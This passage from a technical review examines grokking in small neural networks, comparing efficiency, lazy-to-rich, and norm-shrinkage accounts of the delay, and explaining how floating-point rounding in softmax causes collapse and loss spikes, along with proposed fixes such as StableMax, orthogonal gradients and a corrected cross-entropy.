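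### Measuring efficiency

The first prediction was that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, but the general circuit does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. For pure memorisation, they trained one-layer transformers on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. For the general circuit, they trained on large sets of sums modulo 113 and kept only networks in which the trigonometric pattern made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, weight decay and random starting point, and recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the right answer.

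The memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach a given logit when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. The norms varied widely with the random initialisation, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. The critical dataset size should therefore vary between networks.

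This prediction tests the argument at its base, though somewhat indirectly, since memorised random answers stand in for memorised sums.

### Ungrokking

The account also predicts that a network that has grokked will slowly go back to memorising if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size. The general circuit still gets every remaining example right, but memorising so few examples takes a smaller parameter norm, so weight decay should favour it. Varma and colleagues call this reversal ungrokking.

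The researchers trained networks on the full addition table until test accuracy reached 100%, then removed most of the examples and kept training. In one set of runs, they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten starting points for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell to nearly zero with small enough subsets and settled in between at intermediate sizes. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, as the account predicted.

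Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new material, because it happens without any new material and has a threshold. Since λ cancels, the account also predicts that this threshold should be the same whatever the strength of weight decay. This prediction was not obvious, because stronger decay could plausibly have protected the simpler rule. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at several strengths, and the curves of final accuracy almost coincided. They also found ungrokking in many of nine further tasks from modular arithmetic and group theory, and in most of these the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

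The theory entails both results, provided that training continues long enough. It would have been seriously undermined if grokked networks had kept their accuracy on tiny subsets, or if the threshold had moved steadily with λ. It predicted that there would be a threshold, but not where it would be.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory allows two outcomes. If the more efficient circuit ends up with all the weight, a network either groks or doesn't. If both circuits keep some weight, test accuracy should rise late but stop partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. In the simulation the outcome depends on κ, but the theory does not predict which outcome to expect in a real transformer, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly imply semi-grokking.

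The experiment was hard to run because networks take far longer to grok as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size varies with the starting point. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one whose test accuracy settled at 83%. In many others, test accuracy levelled off partway for a time. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before rising to 100%.

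Six runs out of 200 are enough to show that the behaviour exists. They are weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because finding no runs that stopped halfway would not have refuted the theory.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found semi-grokking again in similar transformers, using 11 starting points per setting. They also found that the critical dataset size depends on the network. With a hidden size of 64, about 3,000 examples were enough for near-perfect test accuracy, while a hidden size of 32 required about 4,000. The original argument did not derive this dependence. Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" differently, for a network that memorises from the start and never generalises, so their work does not replicate the retraining experiment.

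### One threshold or several?

The accuracy a network reaches on a given dataset depends on where it starts, so efficiency alone does not determine it. One network that Varma and colleagues trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked fell to 70% only when their training set was cut to 800 to 1,000 examples. They concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

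The lower figure is probably closer to the true dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the randomly initialised networks had apparently not found the best circuits available.

Learning rate also matters. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127 found the general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised the training data at 0.005. The paper's explanation is that both kinds of solution can be stable near the boundary, and the learning rate affects which one training reaches.

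A network that fails to generalise may also just need more training. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 107, about 2,300 examples, and saw no generalisation in 30,000 iterations. The networks did generalise with distillation, in which they also learned to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. Singh and colleagues describe this as grokking below the critical dataset size. But the network with 1,532 examples, 12% of its table, reached 100% without distillation after about 18 million epochs. Singh and colleagues' 20% may therefore be above the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are equally efficient, in which case distillation sped up generalisation that would have happened anyway.

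### Without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their account's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest, but did not test, that some other pressure, perhaps a tendency of gradient descent itself, also favours the general circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay weakens but doesn't always disappear.

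Singh and colleagues argue that shrinking norms cannot be the main explanation of grokking, because their distilled networks generalised without weight decay while their norms rose. The result does show that shrinking norms are not required. But a network that copies a successful one gets information that ordinary training lacks, so the experiment is weaker evidence about why networks grok on their own.

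Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with one of two other penalties. One favours parameters that are exactly zero, and the other favours weight matrices with few independent directions. Both produced grokking, and with the first penalty the ordinary parameter norm grew even as the network generalised. This counts against always using the ordinary norm to measure a circuit's efficiency, but it fits a broader version of the account, in which efficiency depends on whatever the training penalises. Varma and colleagues' theorem about dividing weight between circuits already covers a family of other norms.

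With ordinary weight decay, the weight norm usually falls. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that it was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a real delay, with a median ratio of 0.42. But the fall isn't essential even in this setting, because networks still grokked when Truong, Doan and colleagues held the total norm fixed throughout training (*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, 2026), though the chosen norm affected how long they took. The efficiency account can accommodate this result, because a more efficient circuit also gives larger logits, and so a lower loss, when the norm is fixed.

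*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses a different measure of which solutions training favours, the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is lower when the parameters can vary more around a solution without raising the loss much. On this account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a general one with a lower coefficient. The paper derives formulas for the coefficient in shallow networks whose neurons square their inputs.

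Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on handwritten digits for about ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked near one million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened without removing any examples from the dataset. Adding weight decay made the drop smaller. The efficiency account assumes weight decay, so the collapse doesn't refute it, but the account doesn't explain the collapse either.

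### Slow circuits and circuits in between

Varma and colleagues also do not explain why the general circuit develops slowly. They set its speed in their simulation and take the slowness as given in their experiments with real networks.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speeds of memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table modulo a prime and timed how long each took to generalise. To time memorisation alone, they used random answers that carried the same amount of information. Small networks generalised before they could have memorised, and they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster. The size at which delays began to appear consistently tracked the size at which the two times crossed, although with a systematic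 offset.

Song and Ye fitted curves to their results for primes up to 139. Extended to larger primes, the curves implied that no network of any size would grok consistently beyond about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This is good evidence for the third ingredient, and it includes an advance prediction of its own. However, Song and Ye measured the time to generalise and did not derive it from how the circuit forms.

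The account also requires two families of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Even modular addition may not meet this condition. Varma and colleagues suspect that the long plateaus in their semi-grokking runs come from a series of general circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. They also expect the circuits a language model needs for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Without a gap between the two families, the account gives no reason to expect a sudden jump.

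## What sets the length of the delay in grokking?

The general circuit may form slowly because a network can fit its training data using the features it starts with, but has to learn better ones before it can generalise.

### Fitting first, learning features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, describe grokking as a change in the way a network learns. In lazy training, the parameters move so little from their starting values θ₀ that the output is almost a linear function of them:

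f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of the input x, and training only decides how much weight each feature gets. This works badly for modular addition because, with random starting values, the features of 3 + 5 are similar to those of 3 + 9, which shares a number, but not to those of 2 + 6, which has the same answer. In rich training the features change, so pairs with the same sum can develop similar features.

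Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for a delay. The network's initial features must be poorly suited to the task, the network must begin training in the lazy regime, and the training set must be of intermediate size. With too little data the network never generalises, and with plenty of data the test loss falls along with the training loss.

Large initial weights make training lazy. In a toy network whose output is the product of two weights, raising the output by 1 takes a change of only 0.5% in each weight if both start at 10, but about a tenfold increase in each if both start at 0.1. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, lists smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger targets as three ways out of the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay with changes of this kind, and their evidence includes image classification and one-layer transformers.

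In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in several setups with large initial weights and small weight decay. Early training favours solutions that overfit, and late training corrects them. The researchers note that gradient descent may favour the better solutions even without weight decay, though the transition may then be less sharp.

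### Sliding towards smaller norms

The lazy-to-rich account explains the order of events better than their timing. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, studied the timing when weight decay is very weak. They treated training as continuous motion:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

A network with many more parameters than training examples usually has a surface of parameter settings with zero training loss. Boursier and colleagues proved that, as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero, training splits into two stages. The parameters first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach this surface. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, they slide slowly along it towards a smaller norm. They slide because weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero, and the loss gradient pushes back only when they move off the surface.

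Boursier and colleagues' theorem is about optimisation and does not show that a smaller norm improves test performance. Gu and colleagues' theorem on smallest-norm solutions partly establishes that connection for modular addition. More seriously, Boursier and colleagues' proof excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because without weight decay the parameters then grow forever. The standard grokking experiments use such tasks. Boursier and colleagues' experiments used regression, where the targets are numbers and the loss can reach zero.

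*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) independently reached a similar result for squared error. Its example is a model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that learns to add from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1) and within about ten steps reach roughly (0, 2), which fits the example but gives the wrong answer to most other sums. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds correctly.

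We can calculate the length of the slide by writing the weights as 1 − d and 1 + d, where d is close to 1 when the slide begins. The training example doesn't affect d, so in Musat's set-up only weight decay changes it, and it shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Test error is proportional to d², so reducing it a hundredfold takes t ≈ 11.5 when λ = 0.1 and t ≈ 115 when λ = 0.01.

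Musat also trained small two-layer networks on modular addition with squared error and compared each parameter update with the direction along the zero-loss surface that lowers the norm fastest. The two matched most closely during grokking. This supports the geometric account in a network that has to learn features, but the experiment still did not use the usual softmax loss.

### A formula for the delay

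Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this picture into a formula:

delay ≈ ln(V₁/V₂) / (ηλ)

V₁ is the squared parameter norm once the network has memorised its training data, V₂ is the squared norm after grokking, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a norm ratio of 10, the delay is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay to about 4,600 steps if the norm ratio stays the same.

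Once the gradient of the training loss is almost zero, each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ, so the norm falls exponentially and the time this takes depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The squared norm falls at a rate of about 2ηλ per step, so pure shrinkage would take only 1,150 steps in the example. This is consistent with Truong and colleagues' theorem, which gives the delay only up to a constant factor.

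They tested the law on 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, where the correct output depends on whether a few hidden bits contain an odd number of ones. They trained one-layer transformers on the arithmetic tasks with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately.

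The headline fits look strong. A straight line in 1/λ explained 97% of the variation in grokking time, a line in 1/η explained 92%, and the measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 with those calculated from the norms. The individual numbers are less convincing:

| Change | Effect according to the law | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 1 to 0.5 | Delay 2.1 times as long | About 2.2 times |
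| Weight decay from 1 to 0.1 | 8.5 times | About 12 times |
| Learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10 times, if the norm ratio is unchanged | Total grokking time 57 times as long |
| Addition to multiplication, modulo 97 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |

The first two rows take into account the norms that Truong and colleagues measured at each setting. For the learning rate, their fitted line does not pass through the origin. At a rate of 0.001, it gives a grokking time slightly below zero, but the actual time was 1,760 steps. They suggest that the norm ratio also changes with the learning rate, but to explain the result, the logarithm of that ratio would have to change nearly sixfold when the rate changes tenfold.

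Truong and colleagues also count some failures to grok as successes for the law. This is fair for the parity networks, whose norms rose after memorisation and which generalised with no delay. It is not fair for the runs with a weight decay of 0.01 or less, because they stopped at 15,000 steps and the formula gives a delay of at least 230,000 steps for a norm ratio of 10.

### Forecasting a run

Nobody can use the formula before training starts, because a forecast requires the norm at memorisation, the rate at which the norm falls and the level where it will settle. Truong and colleagues estimate the last two by tracking the norm for another 50 to 100 steps.

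On 60 runs with the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay, these forecasts had a mean absolute error of 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 were too long. The actual delays varied between runs by about 19% (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If they were roughly normally distributed, guessing the average delay every time would have been off by about 15% on average. The forecasts are therefore of little use for settings that have already been run. They could still be useful for new settings, but these 60 runs did not test that.

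The theory's assumptions also fit the networks only loosely. The main theorem is about ordinary gradient descent with random noise, but at the standard settings that method failed in every run because weight decay shrank the parameters to almost nothing before the network could memorise. For AdamW, the theory gives only a minimum rate of shrinkage, so Truong and colleagues had to measure the actual rate. Their sufficient condition for treating the network as linear near the zero-loss surface requires a width far above 2,000, but their transformers had a width of 128. They argue that the condition is stricter than necessary because the norm did fall almost exponentially. That fall supports the assumed shrinkage, but not the claim that shrinkage alone determines when the network generalises.

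Two months later, the same group published a revised law. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaced the final norm with V\*, the squared norm at which test accuracy jumps, and added a correction κ for AdamW:

delay ≈ ln(V₁/V\*) / (2κηλ)

They set κ to 0.252 and V\* to 2,501 using one combination of settings, then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The mean error was 17.7%, although the delays spanned a 41-fold range. This is much better evidence than the first set of forecasts, because the runs differed and the constants were fixed in advance. Finding the constants still requires a completed grokking run, and they transfer poorly to small tables, with an error of 67% at p = 53.

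The correction also shows that the shrinkage rate is unsettled. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the first paper reports that the squared norm fell by about 0.14% per step, while the second implies about 0.05%. Part of the gap arises because only the first paper fitted a curve that lets the norm level off.

### What if the norm cannot fall?

In the same paper, Truong and colleagues froze the norm or removed weight decay as soon as the network had memorised. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. This seemed to show that the norm has to fall to a threshold before the network can generalise.

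In their next experiment, Truong and colleagues measured the norm at which a network without attention normally grokked addition modulo 59. After memorisation, they held the norm of other copies at 85%, 100%, 115% or 130% of that value. The median grokking times were 1,492, 4,077, 13,426 and 27,925 steps, respectively. Up to about 125%, the time grew roughly as e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the norm relative to its usual value at grokking. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the networks at 130% would have seemed unable to grok, so the earlier frozen runs may have stopped too soon.

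A high norm therefore slows grokking without preventing it. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) investigated why the norm matters by holding it fixed and changing only the output temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Under the usual softmax loss, changing the temperature alone could move the delay across the whole range that changes in the norm had produced. Restoring the logits to their usual scale recovered about 85% of the effect. This is probably because large logits on memorised examples leave very little loss, and so very little gradient to reshape the features. The result brings the norm experiments closer to the lazy-to-rich account, in which output scale also matters.

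The result depends on the architecture. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, so larger weights do not necessarily produce larger outputs. In a transformer of this kind, Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay only by about a factor of two at most.

### An independent comparison

These follow-ups all come from the group that proposed the law. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) varied weight decay on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the table, though not in order to test the law. In networks without attention, raising the decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the mean delay from 220,000 steps to 25,333, a factor of 8.7, which is close to the tenfold cut that an inverse relation predicts. Doubling the decay from there stopped the networks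 from memorising at all.

In their transformers, the delay varied much less regularly with weight decay. At weight decays of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the mean delays were about 203,000, 35,000, 44,000, 65,000 and 24,000 steps. With only three runs per setting, some of the irregularity may be due to chance.

The learning rate, weight decay and norm ratio are not enough to determine the length of the delay. At the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay, Truong and colleagues' transformers took about 1,000 steps to generalise after memorising, while Manir and Rupa's took 44,000. In one of Manir and Rupa's transformers, the squared norm fell about 25-fold between the start of training and grokking. For a fall of that size, the March formula predicts a delay of about 3,200 steps and the May correction predicts about 6,700, but the actual delay was 58,000. The two groups' networks differed in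 width, batch size and amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, cause a similar problem. Manir and Rupa trained two networks with the same weight decay and starting norm, one with ReLU and the other with a smoother function called GELU. The networks grokked at almost the same norm, but the delay was 180,000 steps with ReLU and 54,000 with GELU.

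### Where the theories differ

The accounts overlap on weight decay but make different predictions about other changes:

| Change | Lazy-to-rich account | Norm minimisation after fitting | Delay law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | Shorter delay, or none | Shorter if the network first fits the data nearer the smallest-norm solution | Shorter only if the norm at memorisation falls relative to the final norm |
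| Weaker weight decay | Later transition, but possible even without decay | Delay grows as 1/λ | Delay grows as 1/λ, adjusted for the norms |
| More training data | Delay shrinks and then disappears | No specific prediction | Changes only through the norms |
| Inputs encoded to suit the task | Little or no delay | No specific prediction | Changes only through the norms |

The evidence on the initial scale of the weights is mixed. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by leaving the lazy regime. But when Truong and colleagues started a network with unusually small weights, its norm returned to the usual path and it grokked at about the usual time. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) still saw grokking on modular addition after carefully tuning the initial scale, and they conclude that lazy training may not be the only cause.

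Changing the input encoding had a clearer effect. Xu and colleagues trained a network without attention on 25% of the addition table modulo 113, with four encodings of the numbers. The network generalised after a sharp delay when each number was an unrelated symbol, and also when the numbers were general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI. With binary digits, test accuracy improved steadily. With cosines and sines, the waves that grokked networks learn, the network memorised and generalised at the same time. Binary digits did not remove the jump in test accuracy for multiplication, so the encoding has to suit the task.

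This supports the part of the lazy-to-rich account that attributes the delay to unsuitable starting features. But Xu and colleagues also measured how far each network's effective features, the slopes in the linear approximation, changed during training. The changes were similar with all four encodings, including those that produced no delay. A switch from fixed to changing features therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

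### Borrowing features from a weaker model

Using cosines and sines requires already knowing the solution. Xu and colleagues' method, GrokTransfer, gets useful features from the training data instead. They first train a small model until it does better than chance on unseen examples, even if it is far from perfect. They then multiply its embedding table A by a random matrix B to match the larger model's embedding size, and use the product A × B as the larger model's embedding. Training the larger model adjusts both A and B.

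On modular addition, the larger model then improved on unseen sums almost from the start, with little gap between memorising and generalising. The method also worked on other algorithmic tasks, and a small network without attention could supply the embedding for a transformer. This intervention suggests that the model spends much of the delay finding a good representation. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) makes a similar causal claim, and the speed-up that Jeong and colleagues got by restricting the embeddings also fits this explanation. However, the transfer does not fully isolate the effect of a good representation, because building the embedding from two smaller matrices also limits the forms it can take.

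Xu and colleagues proved that the method removes the delay in one artificial task. Each input has 80,000 coordinates, but the label depends only on whether the first two have the same sign, and the rest are weak noise. An ordinary network with 2,048 neurons fitted 400 training examples by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80. A network with three neurons cannot exceed 75% accuracy on this task, but it learned to pick out the two coordinates that matter. Starting from its features, the larger model can learn the task in a single step of gradient descent. The three-neuron network still took until about epoch 100 to make its own sudden jump, although each of its epochs needed far less computation.

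## What part of grokking was caused by rounding errors?

Theories of the delay assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to limited precision. These rounding errors partly explain two puzzles about grokking.

One puzzle is that networks trained without weight decay often memorise their data and never generalise. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the trigonometric circuit did not form. But networks can grok without weight decay if the training set is large enough.

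The other puzzle concerns sudden spikes in the training loss. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, the method on which AdamW is based. The network fitted its training data by about step 300. From then on, the norm of its output weights alternated between rapid growth and plateaus, and the training loss jumped from near zero at each switch from growth to plateau. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm grew, then changed quickly at the switch. Test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

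Thilak and colleagues called this cycle the slingshot mechanism. They reported that, without regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot. They hypothesised that the weights grow until the loss surface becomes sharply curved, which pushes them into a different region.

### How rounding removes a gradient

The usual 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits of a number, or about seven decimal ones, and records its scale separately, so it can store 0.00000004 accurately. But the next number it can store after 1 is 1 + 2^(−23), or about 1.00000012, and the computer rounds any sum between 1 and the halfway point down to 1.

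This matters when a network is very confident. Define the margin m as the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers together:

m = z(right) − ln Σ exp(z(wrong))

The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before applying softmax, because large exponentials would overflow. The right answer therefore contributes e^0 = 1 to the sum, and the wrong answers together contribute e^(−m).

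Suppose there are two answers with logits 17 and 0, and the first is right. The gradient on the right answer's logit is its probability minus 1, and the gradient on the wrong answer's logit is its probability.

| Quantity | Exact value | 32-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + e^(−17) | 1.0000000414 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.0000000414 | 0 |
| Gradient on the right logit | −0.0000000414 | 0 |
| Gradient on the wrong logit | 0.0000000414 | 0.0000000414 |

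The right answer's gradient becomes zero, while the wrong answer's gradient stays nonzero because the computer never has to add it to 1. The two gradients therefore no longer sum to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this error softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

The threshold depends only on the number format. Maaz (2026) showed in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that with b binary significant digits, the collapse begins at a margin of b ln 2. This is about 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in AI), 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. Earlier papers put the 32-bit threshold at about 16 because they used the whole gap between 1 and the next larger representable number instead of half of it.

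Losing only the right answer's gradient is enough to stop learning. Prieto and colleagues took a network that was on its way to generalising and removed that gradient from epoch 6,000 onwards. The network then stopped improving on unseen sums.

### Why the logits keep growing

A margin of 17 is far more than a network needs to answer correctly, but larger logits still lower the loss, and a network can get them just by enlarging its weights. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c has a simple effect on the output:

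f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

In a three-layer network, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger without changing any of the network's answers. Prieto and colleagues call this scaling naïve loss minimisation and found that it dominates training soon after memorisation. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the parameter updates and the direction of pure scaling reached 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions.

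Networks get into this state when the training data are easy to memorise. The numbers are usually represented by unrelated symbols. When Prieto and colleagues replaced these with random 14-digit binary codes, which are harder to memorise, training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation.

Weight decay works against the scaling by shrinking the weights along the same direction, which keeps the margins from reaching the threshold. This may be why weight decay seemed so necessary for grokking.

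### Preventing the collapse

Prieto and colleagues tested this idea by changing the precision of the softmax calculation. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On training sets large enough for some generalisation, test accuracy improved until the collapse began and then stalled. The stall came earliest with 16-bit precision, later with 32-bit and latest with 64-bit. But when trained on 40% of the addition table, the networks did not grok even with 64-bit precision.

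They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For logits of 17 and 0, StableMax, Prieto and colleagues' replacement for softmax, gives the right answer a probability of 18/19, or about 95%, where softmax gives 99.999996%. The remaining 5% is far too large to be rounded to zero. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks grokked on three standard tasks, including addition with 40% of the table used for training. Their output weights were also concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, although Prieto and colleagues describe that evidence as superficial.

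The parameter norm rose substantially while these networks grokked. It had also risen in Singh and colleagues' distilled networks, but those had a successful network to imitate. Theories of the delay that depend on a falling norm therefore describe training with weight decay, not grokking in general.

However, StableMax does not isolate the effect of rounding, because it also changes the loss in exact arithmetic. A confident network still has a noticeable loss under StableMax, so it can keep learning. StableMax is also not a good general replacement for softmax, since it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, from 69.3% to 65.9%.

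The last of the main interventions targets the scaling itself. Prieto and colleagues' optimiser, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ · ∇L / θ · θ) θ

Networks trained this way generalised without first overfitting, and did so sooner than networks with the best weight decay Prieto and colleagues could find. In plain gradient descent, every such step is at a right angle to θ, so by Pythagoras's theorem

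‖θ(t+1)‖² = ‖θ(t)‖² + η² ‖∇⊥L‖²

and the norm can never fall. This is a stronger challenge to norm-based accounts than StableMax, because the delay disappears in a method that makes a falling norm impossible. It also suggests that much of the ordinary delay is time the network spends scaling up answers it already has.

### From rounding to loss spikes

Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse also causes slingshots. It might, since Nanda and colleagues had already produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation.

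In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the spikes arise. Each possible answer has its own row of output weights, and its logit is the product of that row and the features from the earlier layers. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits sum to zero, so gradient descent does not change the average row. After the collapse, only the positive gradients on the wrong answers remain. They push the average row away from the average feature vector, and the features away from the average row. Each push strengthens the other, so both averages grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

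The growth is uneven across examples, and eventually a few margins fall back below the threshold. The gradients on their right answers suddenly return. What happens next depends on Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

u ← β₁u + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Leaving aside a correction that matters early in training, it moves the parameter by

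η u / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. During the quiet period v shrinks towards zero. When the gradients return, Adam divides them by a number that still reflects the quiet period, and the step is much too large. The step throws the network off its solution and the loss spikes. The large gradients then raise v again, and the cycle can start over.

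Liu and colleagues estimated the size of this step using a typical gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ when the gradient returns. With a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the running averages become u = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ and √v = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a step of about 0.0004. The measured updates clustered around plus and minus 0.0004, some 40 times their usual size of 0.00001. The estimate doesn't account for the size of that increase, because a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the quiet period would produce steps of about 0.00023, not 0.00001.

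The interventions are better evidence. When Liu and colleagues switched only the loss calculation from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, the spikes disappeared. The spikes also disappeared when they subtracted the average gradient from every logit's gradient, which makes the gradients sum to zero again. The curvature hypothesis does not predict either effect. In a narrow network, 64-bit training removed the late spikes but left the oscillations early in training, which seem to come from curvature.

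Thilak and colleagues found that raising Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵ stopped both the slingshots and the grokking. They expected the slingshots to stop, because a larger ε keeps Adam stable at higher curvature. But a larger ε also limits how far Adam can amplify a returning gradient, so the rounding account predicts the same result. The experiment also doesn't establish that slingshots cause grokking. For a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cuts Adam's step more than 700-fold, which could stop a network from generalising whether or not it has spikes.

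### A corrected loss

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the rounding error without changing the mathematics. (Cross-entropy is the name of the usual loss.) Standard code calculates the gradient on the right answer's logit as

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

which becomes zero as soon as the sum rounds to 1. The corrected code calculates

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

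The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic. Rounding the denominator to 1 in the second barely changes its value, because e^(−m) is still in the numerator. In 32-bit arithmetic this works up to a margin of about 88, where e^(−m) becomes too small to store. The correction tests the rounding explanation more cleanly than StableMax does, because it changes only the rounding.

Rounding errors did the clearest damage in networks trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. Test accuracy climbed to 61% with both the standard and the corrected loss code. Around step 1,250, the margin reached the 32-bit threshold of about 16.6, which Barron and colleagues call the precision cliff. A spike then cut test accuracy to 23% with the standard code, while networks with the corrected code continued to 85%. These runs set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the usual value, so Adam could amplify small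 gradients much more.

The account also predicts where the margin should come to rest when there is weight decay. At rest, Adam's step balances the decay:

|g| / (|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

After memorisation, |g| shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). Once it is well below ε, the left side is roughly e^(−m)/ε, and the balance comes at

m ≈ ln(1/ε)

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the resting margin is about 18.4, so in standard code the margin hits the 32-bit cliff at 16.6 before it can settle. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ lowers the resting margin to 16.1, which is below the cliff, so the margin should then settle without spikes in standard code.

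The formula leaves out factors such as λ|θ|, and a tenfold error there would move the predicted margin by 2.3. With the corrected loss, the predictions were within 0.5 of the measured margins. For ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the formula predicts 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. The last prediction is just above the 64-bit cliff of 36.7, so standard code should fail there even in 64-bit arithmetic, and the margin did stall at 30.1.

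Barron and colleagues compared several remedies on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. The table gives average test accuracy.

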